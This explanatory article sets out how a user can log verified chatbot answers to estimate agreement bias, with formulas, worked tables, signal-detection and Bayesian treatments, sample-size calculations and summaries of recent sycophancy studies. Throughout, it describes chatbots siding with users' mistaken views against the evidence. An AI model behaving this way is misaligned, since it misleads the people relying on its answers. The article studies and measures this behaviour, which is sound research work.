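# How many verified outcomes a user needs to estimate a chatbot's agreement bias

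## What a log of checked answers records

In research on AI chatbots, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to side with the user's expressed view more than the evidence warrants. Researchers measure it with scripted prompts, often thousands of them, but an ordinary user usually only suspects it. For example, a user tells the chatbot what they believe, the chatbot agrees, and some weeks later the belief turns out to be false. The chatbot may have agreed because the user stated that belief, or it may have made a mistake it would have made with anyone. The user can't tell which from one case, but a written record of many cases can help if it includes the right information.

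In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they differed considerably on which behaviours qualify. Some papers apply the term to praise of the user's talents or endorsement of the user's feelings. A log of outcomes is little use for studying these behaviours, since events rarely settle whether a compliment was fair. It is better suited to open agreement with a mistaken claim about something verifiable, which Ye and colleagues found in 44 of the 70 papers. They treat sycophancy as a pattern in what models write, without assuming intent, and a log cannot establish intent either.

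### Sycophancy and ordinary error

Suppose a user writes, "Does the warranty on my boiler lapse if I skip the annual service? I think it stays valid." The chatbot agrees. The boiler breaks, and the manufacturer refuses to repair it because the warranty has lapsed.

If the chatbot would have answered correctly had the user stated no view, the stated view changed the answer, and the reply was sycophantic. If it would have told anyone that the warranty stays valid, maybe because older boilers came with looser terms, the reply was an ordinary error. The user sees the same reply in both cases and never sees how the chatbot would have answered without the stated view, which is the only difference between them.

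Researchers obtain the missing reply by asking each question twice, with and without the user's opinion. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that adding a wrong belief to a question ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London.") raised error rates. Some evidence also suggests that sycophancy and ordinary factual errors have different causes inside the model. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of a stated opinion to particular attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. Disabling those heads reduced sycophancy substantially and left factual accuracy largely intact.

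A chatbot seems to give way to the user most often where it knows least. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked GPT-5.4 each question fifty times to see how settled its answer was, then suggested a new, wrong option and let it keep its answer or switch. On business questions it switched 13.9% of the time when all fifty answers had matched and 29.9% when they had not. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models give way more often on questions they had already answered wrongly on their own. Guo and colleagues reserve "pure sycophancy" for giving way despite certainty. A user cannot see how certain the chatbot was, so a log of checked answers can't separate pure sycophancy from giving way when unsure. The user can only estimate the two together, as the agreement bias (s), which is the probability that the chatbot repeats the user's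 stated view whatever its own answer would have been.

### How users say they notice it

Most users who complain of sycophancy have kept no log. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written by 54,014 users on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT between July and December 2025. They then sorted the ways people described detecting sycophancy.

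- Some go by stock phrases of praise at the start of a reply.
- Some test the chatbot on things they already know, or feed it ideas they know to be bad. One user tried weak business plans and reported that it backed every one.
- Others compare the answer with a search engine, a book or another chatbot.
- Others again noticed that the chatbot reversed itself when they reframed the question.

These methods are quick, but each has a limitation. Praise reflects a reply's tone, and a reply full of praise can still be correct. The bad-idea test covers only cases where the user is wrong, and a chatbot that approves every bad plan may just be a poor judge of plans. A second chatbot may make the same mistake as the first. The evidence on these methods comes from a single forum with a young, Western and technically minded membership, and Noshin and colleagues estimated how common each theme was by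 matching keywords, so it is better evidence that people use these methods than of how many do.

Comparing a chatbot's answers with outcomes is slower than the other methods, but it provides a standard from outside any chatbot. Such a standard also seems to matter for trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learned to rely more on helpful AI advisers than on unhelpful ones only when they got feedback on the correct answers.

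### One entry, field by field

An entry for the boiler question might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the warranty lapse if I skip the annual service? |
| Stated view | "I think it stays valid" |
| Confidence | 70% |
| Chatbot's answer | Stays valid |
| Model version | Name and number as the app shows them |
| Date asked | 3 March |
| Outcome | It lapsed (manufacturer's letter) |
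| Date settled | 20 May |

The user records their view and their confidence in it before reading the chatbot's reply, because people who do this afterwards tend to remember having partly agreed with whatever the chatbot wrote.

The log should record the exact words of the user's stated view, because wording can affect how often a chatbot agrees. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited a sycophancy benchmark and compared objections that named a specific answer with objections that did not. In tests on three small open models, naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's assertion by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. "I think it stays valid" and "are you sure?" are therefore different treatments, and an entry that reads only "I had doubts" does not show which one the user gave. The same field should hold any reasons or documents the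 user supplied. If the user pasted in the warranty terms and the chatbot then agreed, it may have been responding to the terms rather than to the user's opinion. Atwell and colleagues (2025) point out in *BASIL* that experiments have this problem too, because a prompt meant to induce sycophancy can contain valid evidence, and then a changed answer may be a rational update.

The model version belongs in each entry because agreement bias varies widely between models. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how far the support a model expresses for a claim moves with the user's apparent stance. A score of 20 means the model's support moves about a fifth as far as the user's. In August 2026, the current flagship models' scores in conversation ranged from roughly zero (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19 when the user assigned a task that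 rested on a dubious claim instead of discussing the claim. A user who changes chatbot halfway through a log, or moves from asking questions to assigning work, may not notice that the new entries belong in a separate log.

### Which entries count

A checked answer is a logged chatbot answer to a question whose outcome is now known. It is usable if the user stated a view and the chatbot's answer took a side.

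The middle condition, partial deference, has no place in a yes-or-no log. Botas and colleagues give the example of an employee whose boss is sure that a deal will close. The employee is nearly certain it will not, but says that things might not work out, though there is still hope. The user can set such replies aside but should count them, because otherwise a chatbot that turns vague whenever the user is wrong will look less biased in the log than it is.

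Only the first reply should count, because changing an answer after the user objects is a different behaviour. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven frontier models with follow-up lines that asserted the opposite verdict and with lines that only challenged the answer. In free replies to moral questions, the models' rankings under the two kinds of line were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of -0.01.

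### The four cells

Each checked answer falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the user was right and whether the chatbot agreed. The counts below are calculated for a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. They assume a user who is right 70% of the time, a chatbot whose own answers are right 85% of the time whether or not the user is right, and an agreement bias of 20%.

| | Chatbot agreed | Chatbot disagreed | Total |
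|---|---|---|---|
| User right | 616 | 84 | 700 |
| User wrong | 96 | 204 | 300 |

The true agreement rate (A_R) is how often the chatbot agrees when the user is right, which is 616 out of 700 cases, or 88%. The false agreement rate (A_W) is how often it agrees when the user is wrong, which is 96 out of 300 cases, or 32%. Without bias, the rates would be 85% and 15%. The bias raises A_W by 17 points but A_R by only 3, because a chatbot that is usually right already agrees with most users who are right and has little room to agree more often.

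The 96 false agreements are the cases that make users suspicious. Of these, 45 would have happened without the bias because the chatbot's own answer was also wrong. The bias caused the other 51. So even when a chatbot repeats the user's view a fifth of the time, a single false agreement is about as likely to come from ordinary error as from sycophancy.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) use a similar grid in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* and label agreement with a false claim "sycophantic agreement", as when a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees. They can do this because they keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, which removes ignorance as an explanation. A personal log has no such filter, so its false agreements mix sycophancy with ignorance.

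When a question has more than two possible answers, the user and the chatbot can both be wrong and still disagree, so a chatbot that disagrees with a mistaken user isn't necessarily right. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) count these cases separately, as independent errors, in *When Truth Is Overridden*. A user can do the same by writing down the chatbot's actual answer, not just whether it agreed.

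### Why the overall rates mislead

Neither accuracy nor overall agreement can replace the four cells. Either number can be the same for a biased chatbot and an unbiased one, as these calculated cases show.

| Case | User right | Own accuracy (q) | Agreement bias (s) | Overall accuracy | Overall agreement | A_R | A_W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 70% | 85% | 20% | 82% | 71% | 88% | 32% |
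| Weaker chatbot, no bias | 70% | 82% | 0% | 82% | 63% | 82% | 18% |
| Better-informed user, no bias | 80% | 85% | 0% | 85% | 71% | 85% | 15% |

The biased chatbot has the same accuracy as a slightly weaker one with no bias. If the user were right 85% of the time, the same as the chatbot, the bias would leave accuracy unchanged. With a still better user, the bias would raise accuracy, because agreeing with someone who is right produces correct answers. Atwell and colleagues criticise accuracy-based measures for counting only the switches that end in a wrong answer.

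Overall agreement has the opposite weakness, because it depends heavily on the user. A chatbot often, and rightly, agrees with a well-informed user. Gupta and colleagues advise benchmark builders to report movement towards right and wrong answers separately, because a change in the mix of questions can by itself shift a pooled rate. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise recommends separate measures of agreement and correctness. A log therefore needs to keep A_R and A_W separate, since the agreement bias depends on both.

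### Reading small numbers

The checked answers are a sample from which the user wants to infer how the chatbot behaves in general. Suppose the log holds 20 cases in which the user was wrong, and the chatbot agreed in 6 of them. The observed A_W is 30%, but another 20 cases would probably have given a different figure. The standard error measures how much the figure typically varies from sample to sample. For a proportion p from n cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.3 × 0.7/20), or about 10 percentage points.

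A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, which gives a range of 10% to 50%. If someone drew many samples and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. With 80 cases and 24 agreements, the observed rate is still 30%, but the interval narrows to between 20% and 40%, because halving the width takes four times as many cases.

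The formula is unreliable when the observed rate is close to 0% or 100%. If the chatbot never agreed with a wrong view in the log, the standard error would be zero, even though its true rate of agreement would still be uncertain. According to Huang and Zhang, a model that answers a question the same way 21 times out of 21 could still give the other answer up to 13% of the time.

Any rule for declaring a chatbot biased can flag an unbiased chatbot, which is a false alarm, or miss a biased one. Take the rule "suspect bias if it agrees with at least 7 of 20 wrong views". An unbiased chatbot with 85% own accuracy agrees with 3 of them on average, but reaches 7 by chance about 2% of the time. The biased chatbot of the worked example reaches 7 only 47% of the time. This is the rule's power, the probability that a test detects a bias of a given size when it exists. Lowering the threshold to 6 raises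 the power to 66% and the false alarm rate to nearly 7%. With the sample fixed, changing the threshold makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely, but adding cases can reduce both.

A user who counts 5 agreements in 20 has thus learned rather little, and cannot conclude that the chatbot is unbiased. Gupta and colleagues caution that a real effect can be too small for a given sample to detect, and Huang and Zhang call an effect whose interval includes zero "unresolved" rather than absent. The rule also depends on the 15% of wrong views that this chatbot would have shared without any bias, a figure no real user knows in advance. To estimate it, the user needs the other row of the table, which covers the cases in which they were right.

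## How agreement bias is separated from ordinary error

Cases in which the user was right help distinguish agreement bias from ordinary error. A chatbot that gets worse at answering agrees with more of the user's wrong views and fewer of the right ones, while one that starts copying the user agrees with more of both.

### The copying model

In a simple model of this difference, the chatbot copies the user's stated view with probability s, the agreement bias, and otherwise gives its own answer, which is right with probability q. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a similar chatbot, which replies sycophantically with probability π and impartially otherwise. Its sycophantic replies go beyond copying the user's opinion by choosing whichever claim would most strengthen it. The paper gives 50% to 70%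 as an order-of-magnitude estimate of π, based on measurements from 2025, which is far above the 20% in the worked example.

On a question with two possible answers, the chatbot can agree with a user who is right in two ways. It can copy, or it can reach the right answer itself:

A_R = s + (1 − s)q

If the user is wrong, the chatbot agrees by copying or by making the same mistake itself, which happens with probability 1 − q:

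A_W = s + (1 − s)(1 − q)

Adding the equations removes q, because q and 1 − q sum to 1. What remains is A_R + A_W = 2s + (1 − s) = 1 + s, and therefore:

s = A_R + A_W − 1

Without bias, the two agreement rates add up to 100%, however accurate the chatbot is. They are 85% and 15% in the worked example, and 50% and 50% for a chatbot that flips a coin. Any excess over 100% is agreement that the chatbot's own answers can't account for.

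The cell counts of the worked example follow from the same two equations.

| Per 1,000 questions | Copies the user | Own answer agrees | Own answer disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User right | 140 | 476 | 84 | 700 |
| User wrong | 60 | 36 | 204 | 300 |

The user sees only the totals, 616 and 96 agreements. These give agreement rates of 0.88 and 0.32, and 0.88 + 0.32 − 1 = 0.20, which is the bias that went into the model. The lower row has 60 copies, but the bias caused only 51 mistakes, because in the other 9 cases the chatbot's own answer was also wrong.

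The chatbot's rates of disagreement give its own accuracy, q. In this model, copying the user never produces a disagreement, so every disagreement is the chatbot's own answer. The chatbot disagrees with 68% of wrong views, where its answer is correct, and with 12% of right views, where its answer is a mistake. Vennemeyer and colleagues call such a mistake "incorrect disagreement", as when the user says that 18 − 12 is 6 and the chatbot answers 5. Dividing 68 by 68 + 12 gives a q of 85%.

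The formula requires q to be the same in both rows, so it fails if the questions the user gets wrong are also harder for the chatbot. It also measures only the difference between how often the chatbot copies the user and how often it contradicts them, regardless of whether the user is right. If the chatbot in the worked example copied the user 20% of the time and contradicted them in this way another 20%, it would agree with 71% of right views and 29% of wrong ones, and the formula would give no bias and an own accuracy of 71%. A chatbot that contradicts more than it copies has a negative s.

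Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy might only make a chatbot disagree more often, whether or not the user is right. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) therefore tests such instructions on users with correct beliefs as well as users with incorrect ones, to see whether the instructions also change replies that needed no correction.

### Why false agreements cannot settle it alone

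A user who counts only false agreements has one number and two unknowns. A false agreement rate of 32% fits all of these chatbots:

| Agreement bias (s) | Own accuracy (q) | A_W | A_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 32% | 68% |
| 10% | 76% | 32% | 78% |
| 20% | 85% | 32% | 88% |
| 32% | 100% | 32% | 100% |

The top row describes an unbiased chatbot that is wrong about a third of the time, and the bottom row describes one that would never make a mistake if the user didn't share a view. Collecting more false agreements would make the 32% more precise but wouldn't help distinguish the two. The right-hand column does distinguish them, because if users stated 700 correct views, the unbiased chatbot would agree with 476 and the chatbot in the worked example with 616.

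Cases where the user was right are not enough to reveal agreement bias, because a model that simply confirms the user's answer will look accurate in them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses training examples in which a user gives the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. Models trained this way learn to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones. The paper reports how often the model agrees with wrong answers, and separately how accurate it is when the user gives the right answer and when the user gives none.

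Some benchmarks use a blunter rule. One task in *SyPS* (2026), which measures how much sycophancy depends on the wording of a prompt, counts every "agree" as sycophantic. This may be reasonable for statements that researchers chose because they deserve a challenge. In the worked example, the rule would label 712 of the 1,000 replies sycophantic, although 616 of them agreed with a user who was right.

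### Questions with more than two answers

When a question has many possible answers, an unbiased chatbot seldom gives the same wrong answer as the user. Suppose a question has four options, and a chatbot is right 85% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three. Without bias, it would repeat a given wrong answer 5% of the time, compared with 15% if there were only two options. With a bias of 20%, its false agreement rate would be 24%, and the two-answer formula would give 0.88 + 0.24 − 1 = 0.12 instead of the true 0.20.

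Comparing the chatbot's accuracy when the user is right with its accuracy when the user is wrong avoids the problem. The first is s + (1 − s)q and the second is (1 − s)q, so the difference is s, whatever the number of options. In the worked example it is 88% − 68% = 20%. For two-answer questions this is the same formula as before, because a chatbot that disagrees with a wrong view must be right.

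A user who recorded only whether the chatbot agreed, and not what it answered, can still set limits on s. If none of the chatbot's own errors match the user's, s equals A_W. If all of them match, s equals A_R + A_W − 1. In the four-option example, these limits are 24% and 12%. The true value of s will often be lower than an estimate that assumes errors are spread evenly, because some mistakes are popular. Many people who get the capital of Australia wrong say Sydney, and a chatbot that gets it wrong is likely to say the same.

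The results of an experiment in *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) show this accuracy gap. Arvin gave 14,042 four-option exam questions to five OpenAI models, now well behind the best available, sometimes with no hint and sometimes with a student's remark naming one or two options. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest, answered 68% correctly without a hint. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 points when the student mentioned wrong ones, a gap of about 30 points. Arvin reports an effect of 8% for GPT-4o.

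### When copying depends on the question

Arvin's results also suggest that the copying model is too simple, because GPT-4.1-nano seems to have followed the student more readily when its own answer was wrong. A chatbot that is right 68% of the time has 68 correct answers in every hundred that a wrong hint could change, but only 32 wrong ones that a right hint could correct. If it copied hints at a constant rate, wrong hints would lower its accuracy about twice as much as right hints raised it. For GPT-4.1-nano, the two changes were about equal, though this comparison is rough because it uses the largest changes over several wordings. Arvin also found that the models largely resisted hints towards very implausible options.

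When the user is right, copying can change only answers that would have been wrong, and when the user is wrong, it can change only answers that would have been right. If these two kinds of answer have different copying rates, the formula for s, A_R + A_W − 1, still gives the average of the two rates, weighted by how common each kind is, but the estimate of q is no longer valid.

A model from psychology makes the difference concrete. *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation*, a study of how people judge what they and others can see, uses a method known as process dissociation. It assumes that controlled judgement comes first and that an automatic response decides only when this fails. Applied to a chatbot, this means that the chatbot agrees with the user by default only on questions it cannot answer itself. The formulas then give:

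- the chance that it can answer the question itself: A_R − A_W = 0.88 − 0.32 = 56%
- the chance that it agrees with the user when it can't: 0.32 / (1 − 0.56) = 73%

These numbers are very different from a 20% bias and 85% accuracy, but they produce the same log. Both accounts also agree on when there is no bias, because a chatbot that sides with the user on half of its guesses has agreement rates that add up to 100%. But if the user stated no view, the copying model predicts that the chatbot would be correct 85% of the time, while process dissociation, with guesses split evenly, predicts 78%. A log that contains only questions with stated views cannot be used to tell which account is right.

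### The same two rates in signal detection theory

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, offers another way to read A_R and A_W. It treats agreement with a right view as a hit and agreement with a wrong view as a false alarm. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(88%) is about 1.17 and z(32%) is about −0.47. Two measures follow:

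d′ = z(A_R) − z(A_W)

c = −½[z(A_R) + z(A_W)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the chatbot's replies separate right views from wrong ones. The criterion, c, measures how readily it agrees, and a negative c means the chatbot leans towards agreement. In the worked example, d′ is about 1.64 and c is about −0.35. Without the bias, they would be 2.07 and 0.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why two measures help. On a test of when to call a software tool, the models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

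Copying the user's view changes both c and d′, so the two measures don't cleanly separate sycophancy from ignorance. In the theory, a judge weighs the evidence and agrees once it passes a threshold, and lowering the threshold changes c but not d′. If the chatbot in the worked example had kept its d′ of 2.07 and only lowered its threshold to a c of −0.35, it would agree with about 92% of right views and 25% of wrong ones. Instead, it ignores the evidence and copies the user on a fifth of the questions. Those replies contain no information about whether the user is right, so d′ falls. Judged by d′ alone, the biased chatbot would look the same as an unbiased one that is right 79% of the time.

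A threshold is still a plausible explanation for how some chatbots behave, because they give in more easily when unsure. Dong and colleagues shifted the threshold of four open models by training each on a modified copy of itself, without significantly changing the models' sensitivity. The task was deciding whether to act, so the result shows that a language model's threshold can move separately from its sensitivity, but not whether a user's opinion moves it.

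For a personal log, s has the practical advantages of being a percentage of replies and being defined even if the chatbot never agreed with a wrong view. By contrast, z(0%) is infinite, so researchers usually adjust the counts. For example, *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* applies the log-linear correction, which adds half a case each to the hits and false alarms and one case to each total. If the chatbot agreed with none of 20 wrong views, the corrected rate would be 0.5 out of 21.

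### The parallel with surveys

Survey researchers face a similar problem in acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with a statement whatever its content. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one way to measure it, which is to check how often people agree with opposite statements. Someone who agrees both that they are usually tired and that they are usually full of energy is probably not responding to the content. A chatbot whose two agreement rates add up to more than 100% shows the same pattern across a log, and opposed-view pairs test for it within a single question.

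Questionnaire designers often word half their items in reverse. *Measuring single constructs by single items* says this is necessary to separate content from acquiescence, but that the resulting measure is rough, partly because respondents are unlikely to acquiesce equally to the two wordings. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* says that reversing items does not stop anyone from acquiescing. A log that contains both right and wrong views has the same limits, since it can measure the bias but not reduce it, and it relies on the two groups of questions being comparable.

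The wording of a question can also create what looks like agreement bias. Dong and colleagues also asked their questions in reverse, so that "no" meant "act", and found that the apparent caution of four models was mostly a preference for the word "no". A chatbot that prefers "yes" would seem to side with a user who always asks "It stays valid, doesn't it?" The user can guard against this by stating some views as negatives.

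### When the user's view is evidence

Under the strict reading of s, all copying is a fault. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports broad agreement that "substantive" deference, in which a model's judgement shifts with the user's, is undesirable. But people often learn from each other's opinions. Botas and colleagues point out that nobody would call a patient sycophantic for changing their mind after hearing a doctor's diagnosis.

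A user who is right 70% of the time supplies evidence whenever they state a view. Suppose the chatbot is 60% confident that the boiler warranty lapses, and the user thinks it stays valid. If the chatbot's and the user's errors are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the chatbot's odds of 60 to 40 by the user's 30 to 70, which leaves a 39% chance that the warranty lapses, so the chatbot should switch. If it had started at 90%, it would end at 79% and should keep its answer with somewhat less confidence. A rational chatbot defers to this user when its initial confidence is below 70%.

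Such a chatbot can have a large s without any sycophancy. Suppose it is 95% confident on three quarters of the questions and 55% confident on the rest, and is right exactly that often. Its own accuracy is then 85%, as in the worked example. On the uncertain quarter, it always adopts the user's view, because the user is right on 70% of those questions and the chatbot on only 55%. It then agrees with 96% of the user's right views and 29% of the wrong ones, so s is 25%, higher than in the worked example. Its overall accuracy rises from 85% to 89%. The chatbot in the worked example copies the user at random, even on questions it would almost certainly have gotten right, and its accuracy drops to 82%.

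The argument has weak points when applied to real chatbots. Questions that are hard for the chatbot may also be hard for the user, and if the user is right on only 55% of them, the dividing line falls to 55%. A new chat also gives the chatbot no information about the user's record, and supplying it may not be enough. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave language models a base rate for judging whether texts were written by humans or AI, and compared their answers with an ideal observer's. Models with only initial training adjusted too little, and most models trained further as assistants adjusted too much.

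### Who makes the claim and who reads the answer

Some recent experiments suggest that chatbots treat a user's opinion partly as evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave multiple-choice exam questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. For their main tests, they kept questions that the model answered correctly, then added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. They used the wrong option that another language model picked as most plausible, which is harder to resist than a random one. The sentence attributed the claim to the user, a friend or stranger, an expert, a textbook, several agreeing sources or a lookup tool.

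Pleasing the user doesn't fully explain sycophancy, because the same claim still influenced the models when it came from someone else. Credible outside sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did, and a source had more influence the more accurate the prompt said it was. When the user and a professor endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the professor's. The user still had some extra influence, because an unsupported claim from the user changed the models' answers more often than the same claim from an unremarkable third party.

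Shapira and colleagues then told models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. In both cases, they said that only factual correctness counted. A model that agreed to win approval should have agreed less when the user wouldn't see the answer, but the user's false claim had about the same effect either way. The models also answered comprehension questions about the arrangement, and a side task tested whether they could use that information, which makes it less likely that they had overlooked who would read the answer. The finding doesn't rule out that training for human approval created the habit of agreeing, because the habit could persist even when agreeing wins no approval.

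The model that deferred less to users was also much less likely to accept suggestions from a credible source, such as a textbook. In a comparison that included correct suggestions for questions the model had got wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. A user who picks a chatbot for its low s may therefore be picking one that also resists correction from reliable sources.

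Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is a failure of ordinary updating in which the model gives the user's word too much weight. They also argue that whether an update was warranted depends on the support available when the model answered, not on whether the new answer proved correct. A model can be wrong despite good evidence, or guess correctly without any. If the boiler owner had pasted in official terms that the manufacturer had since withdrawn, a chatbot that relied on them would have updated sensibly and still been wrong.

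The formula for s uses outcomes to sort the user's views into right and wrong, then measures how far the chatbot's answers follow those views. It does not use outcomes to grade individual replies, so a log of outcomes can still be used. Outcomes can't show whether the chatbot had good reason to follow the user's views.

### A Bayesian standard

*BASIL* tries to separate agreement bias from ordinary error without using actual outcomes. The experimenters ask a model how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. From these answers, they use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the model should give after learning the evidence. They compare this with the probability it gives when nobody offers an opinion, when a named third party predicts the outcome, and when the user does. The third party serves as a control because an opinion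 may be evidence about the outcome whoever holds it.

The results differed a lot between models, all of which are now small or dated. With GPT-4o mini, a third party's opinion produced most of the shift. It would move the model from 50% to 58%, and attributing the opinion to the user would move it to 60%. With Llama 3.2 3B, a third party's opinion had almost no effect, while the user's would move the model from 50% to about 63%. A log would show deference in both models, but only Llama's deference depended almost entirely on the opinion being the user's.

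Deference to the user sometimes reduced a model's error. When a model had adjusted its probability less than Bayes' rule required, the user's opinion usually pushed it closer to the right probability, though for what *BASIL* regards as the wrong reason. The opinion generally increased the error when the model had already adjusted too far. This standard tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, not whether they are realistic, so a model with absurd but consistent assumptions would pass.

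In a personal log, s measures total deference to stated views, and sycophancy is only the part of that deference that the evidence did not warrant. If a user's yes-or-no views are right half the time, a bare opinion carries no information, so all of s is unwarranted. If the user is right 70% of the time, some of the deference may be warranted. How much depends on whether the chatbot defers on the questions where the user is more likely than the chatbot to be right. Because s is an average over all questions, it does not show which questions those were.

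## How many checked answers are needed when every outcome is known

The sampling error in an estimate of s depends on the number of checked answers and on how they divide between right and wrong views. The calculations below use the copying model and assume that the user records every outcome correctly, asks unrelated questions and calculates the result once, after a planned number of answers. Testing after every new answer would raise the false alarm rate.

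### The error in the estimate

The estimate of s is A_R + A_W − 1. The two rates come from separate sets of questions, so their errors are independent and their variances, which are squared standard errors, add up:

Var(s) = A_R(1 − A_R)/n_R + A_W(1 − A_W)/n_W

Here n_R is the number of checked answers in which the user was right and n_W the number in which the user was wrong. With 100 checked answers in the worked example, these are 70 and 30. The right views contribute 0.88 × 0.12/70, or 0.0015, to the variance, and the wrong views contribute 0.32 × 0.68/30, or 0.0073. The total is 0.0088, and its square root gives a standard error of about 9.4 percentage points. A user who observed exactly the expected rates would estimate a bias of 20%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 38%. A hundred checked answers are barely enough to suggest a bias and far too few to estimate its size precisely.

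### Two sample-size formulas

For planning, it is easier to write the variance as V/N, where N is the total number of checked answers and u is the share of views that are right:

V = A_R(1 − A_R)/u + A_W(1 − A_W)/(1 − u)

In the worked example, V is 0.876. A user who wants a 95% interval that extends no more than h either side of the estimate needs

N = 1.96² × V/h²

For an interval of ±10 points, this is 3.84 × 0.876/0.01, or about 337 checked answers.

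It takes fewer answers to find out whether there is any bias at all. Suppose the user will report a bias if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which an unbiased chatbot would reach 5% of the time. For 80% power, a chatbot with a bias of s must pass that threshold in four logs out of five. This requires

N = (1.96√V₀ + 0.84√V₁)²/s²

V₀ is the value of V without bias, and V₁ is its value with bias. The number 0.84 is the 80th percentile of the standard normal distribution. Without bias, the agreement rates would be 85% and 15%, so V₀ is 0.607. The formula then gives (1.53 + 0.79)²/0.04, or about 134 checked answers.

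The table gives the same calculation for other biases and other users, always with a chatbot whose own accuracy is 85%. The numbers are rounded up.

| Aim | User right 50% | User right 70% | User right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a bias of 50% | 18 | 22 | 54 |
| Detect a bias of 20% | 108 | 134 | 326 |
| Detect a bias of 10% | 420 | 513 | 1,226 |
| Detect a bias of 5% | 1,644 | 1,985 | 4,698 |
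| Measure a bias of 20% to within 10 points | 249 | 337 | 881 |

Detecting a bias half as large takes roughly four times as many checked answers. A user who checks the answers to three questions a week would need about ten months to detect a bias of 20% and more than three years to detect one of 10%.

The figure of 134 is slightly too low because it treats the chatbot's own accuracy as known, while a real user would have to estimate it from the log. Without bias, the chatbot would be equally accurate whether the user was right or wrong, so the natural estimate is its overall accuracy, which the bias has lowered to 82%. Using 82% in V₀ raises the requirement to about 148 answers, and with only 134 the power is about 76%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a simpler formula for comparing two language models, with a single variance in place of V₀ and V₁. Using V₁ as that variance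 gives 172 answers for this log. A user who calculates the standard error directly from the two observed agreement rates should plan for 172.

The number of checked answers needed also depends on the chatbot's own accuracy, because its ordinary errors make the bias harder to detect. To detect a bias of 20%, the same user would need about 66 checked answers if that accuracy were 95%, and about 201 if it were 70%.

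### Why the user's mistakes are the scarce cases

The 134 answers consist of about 94 right views and 40 wrong ones. A user who is right 90% of the time needs 326 answers, including about 33 wrong views. This user needs nearly as many mistakes but makes them less often, so the log has to be much longer. A user who is right 95% of the time would need 623 answers to collect 31 mistakes. Even with unlimited right views, a user would still need about 30 wrong ones, because A_W would still be uncertain.

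Counting the user's mistakes is therefore more useful than counting entries. A log with 300 entries and 8 mistakes provides little evidence about agreement bias. The user can collect mistakes faster by logging questions they are less confident about, but the estimate then applies to those questions, which may also be harder for the chatbot.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test for a rare disease. In a 1996 article on sample size and disease prevalence, Buderer first calculates how many sick patients are needed to estimate sensitivity, the share of sick patients the test detects. She then divides by the prevalence to get the number of people to recruit. She does a corresponding calculation for specificity, the share of healthy people the test clears, and uses the larger of the two totals.

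In a log, the "disease" is a mistaken view, and the chatbot detects it by disagreeing. In the worked example, the chatbot's sensitivity is 68%, its specificity is 88%, and s is the difference between them. Estimating the sensitivity to within 10 points takes about 84 mistaken views, and with a prevalence of 30%, the user must check about 279 answers to find them. Estimating the specificity with the same precision takes 58 checked answers. Buderer's method requires the larger total, 279, because each rate needs to be precise only on its own. Estimating s to within 10 points requires the sum of the two totals, 337, because the errors in both rates add to the error in s.

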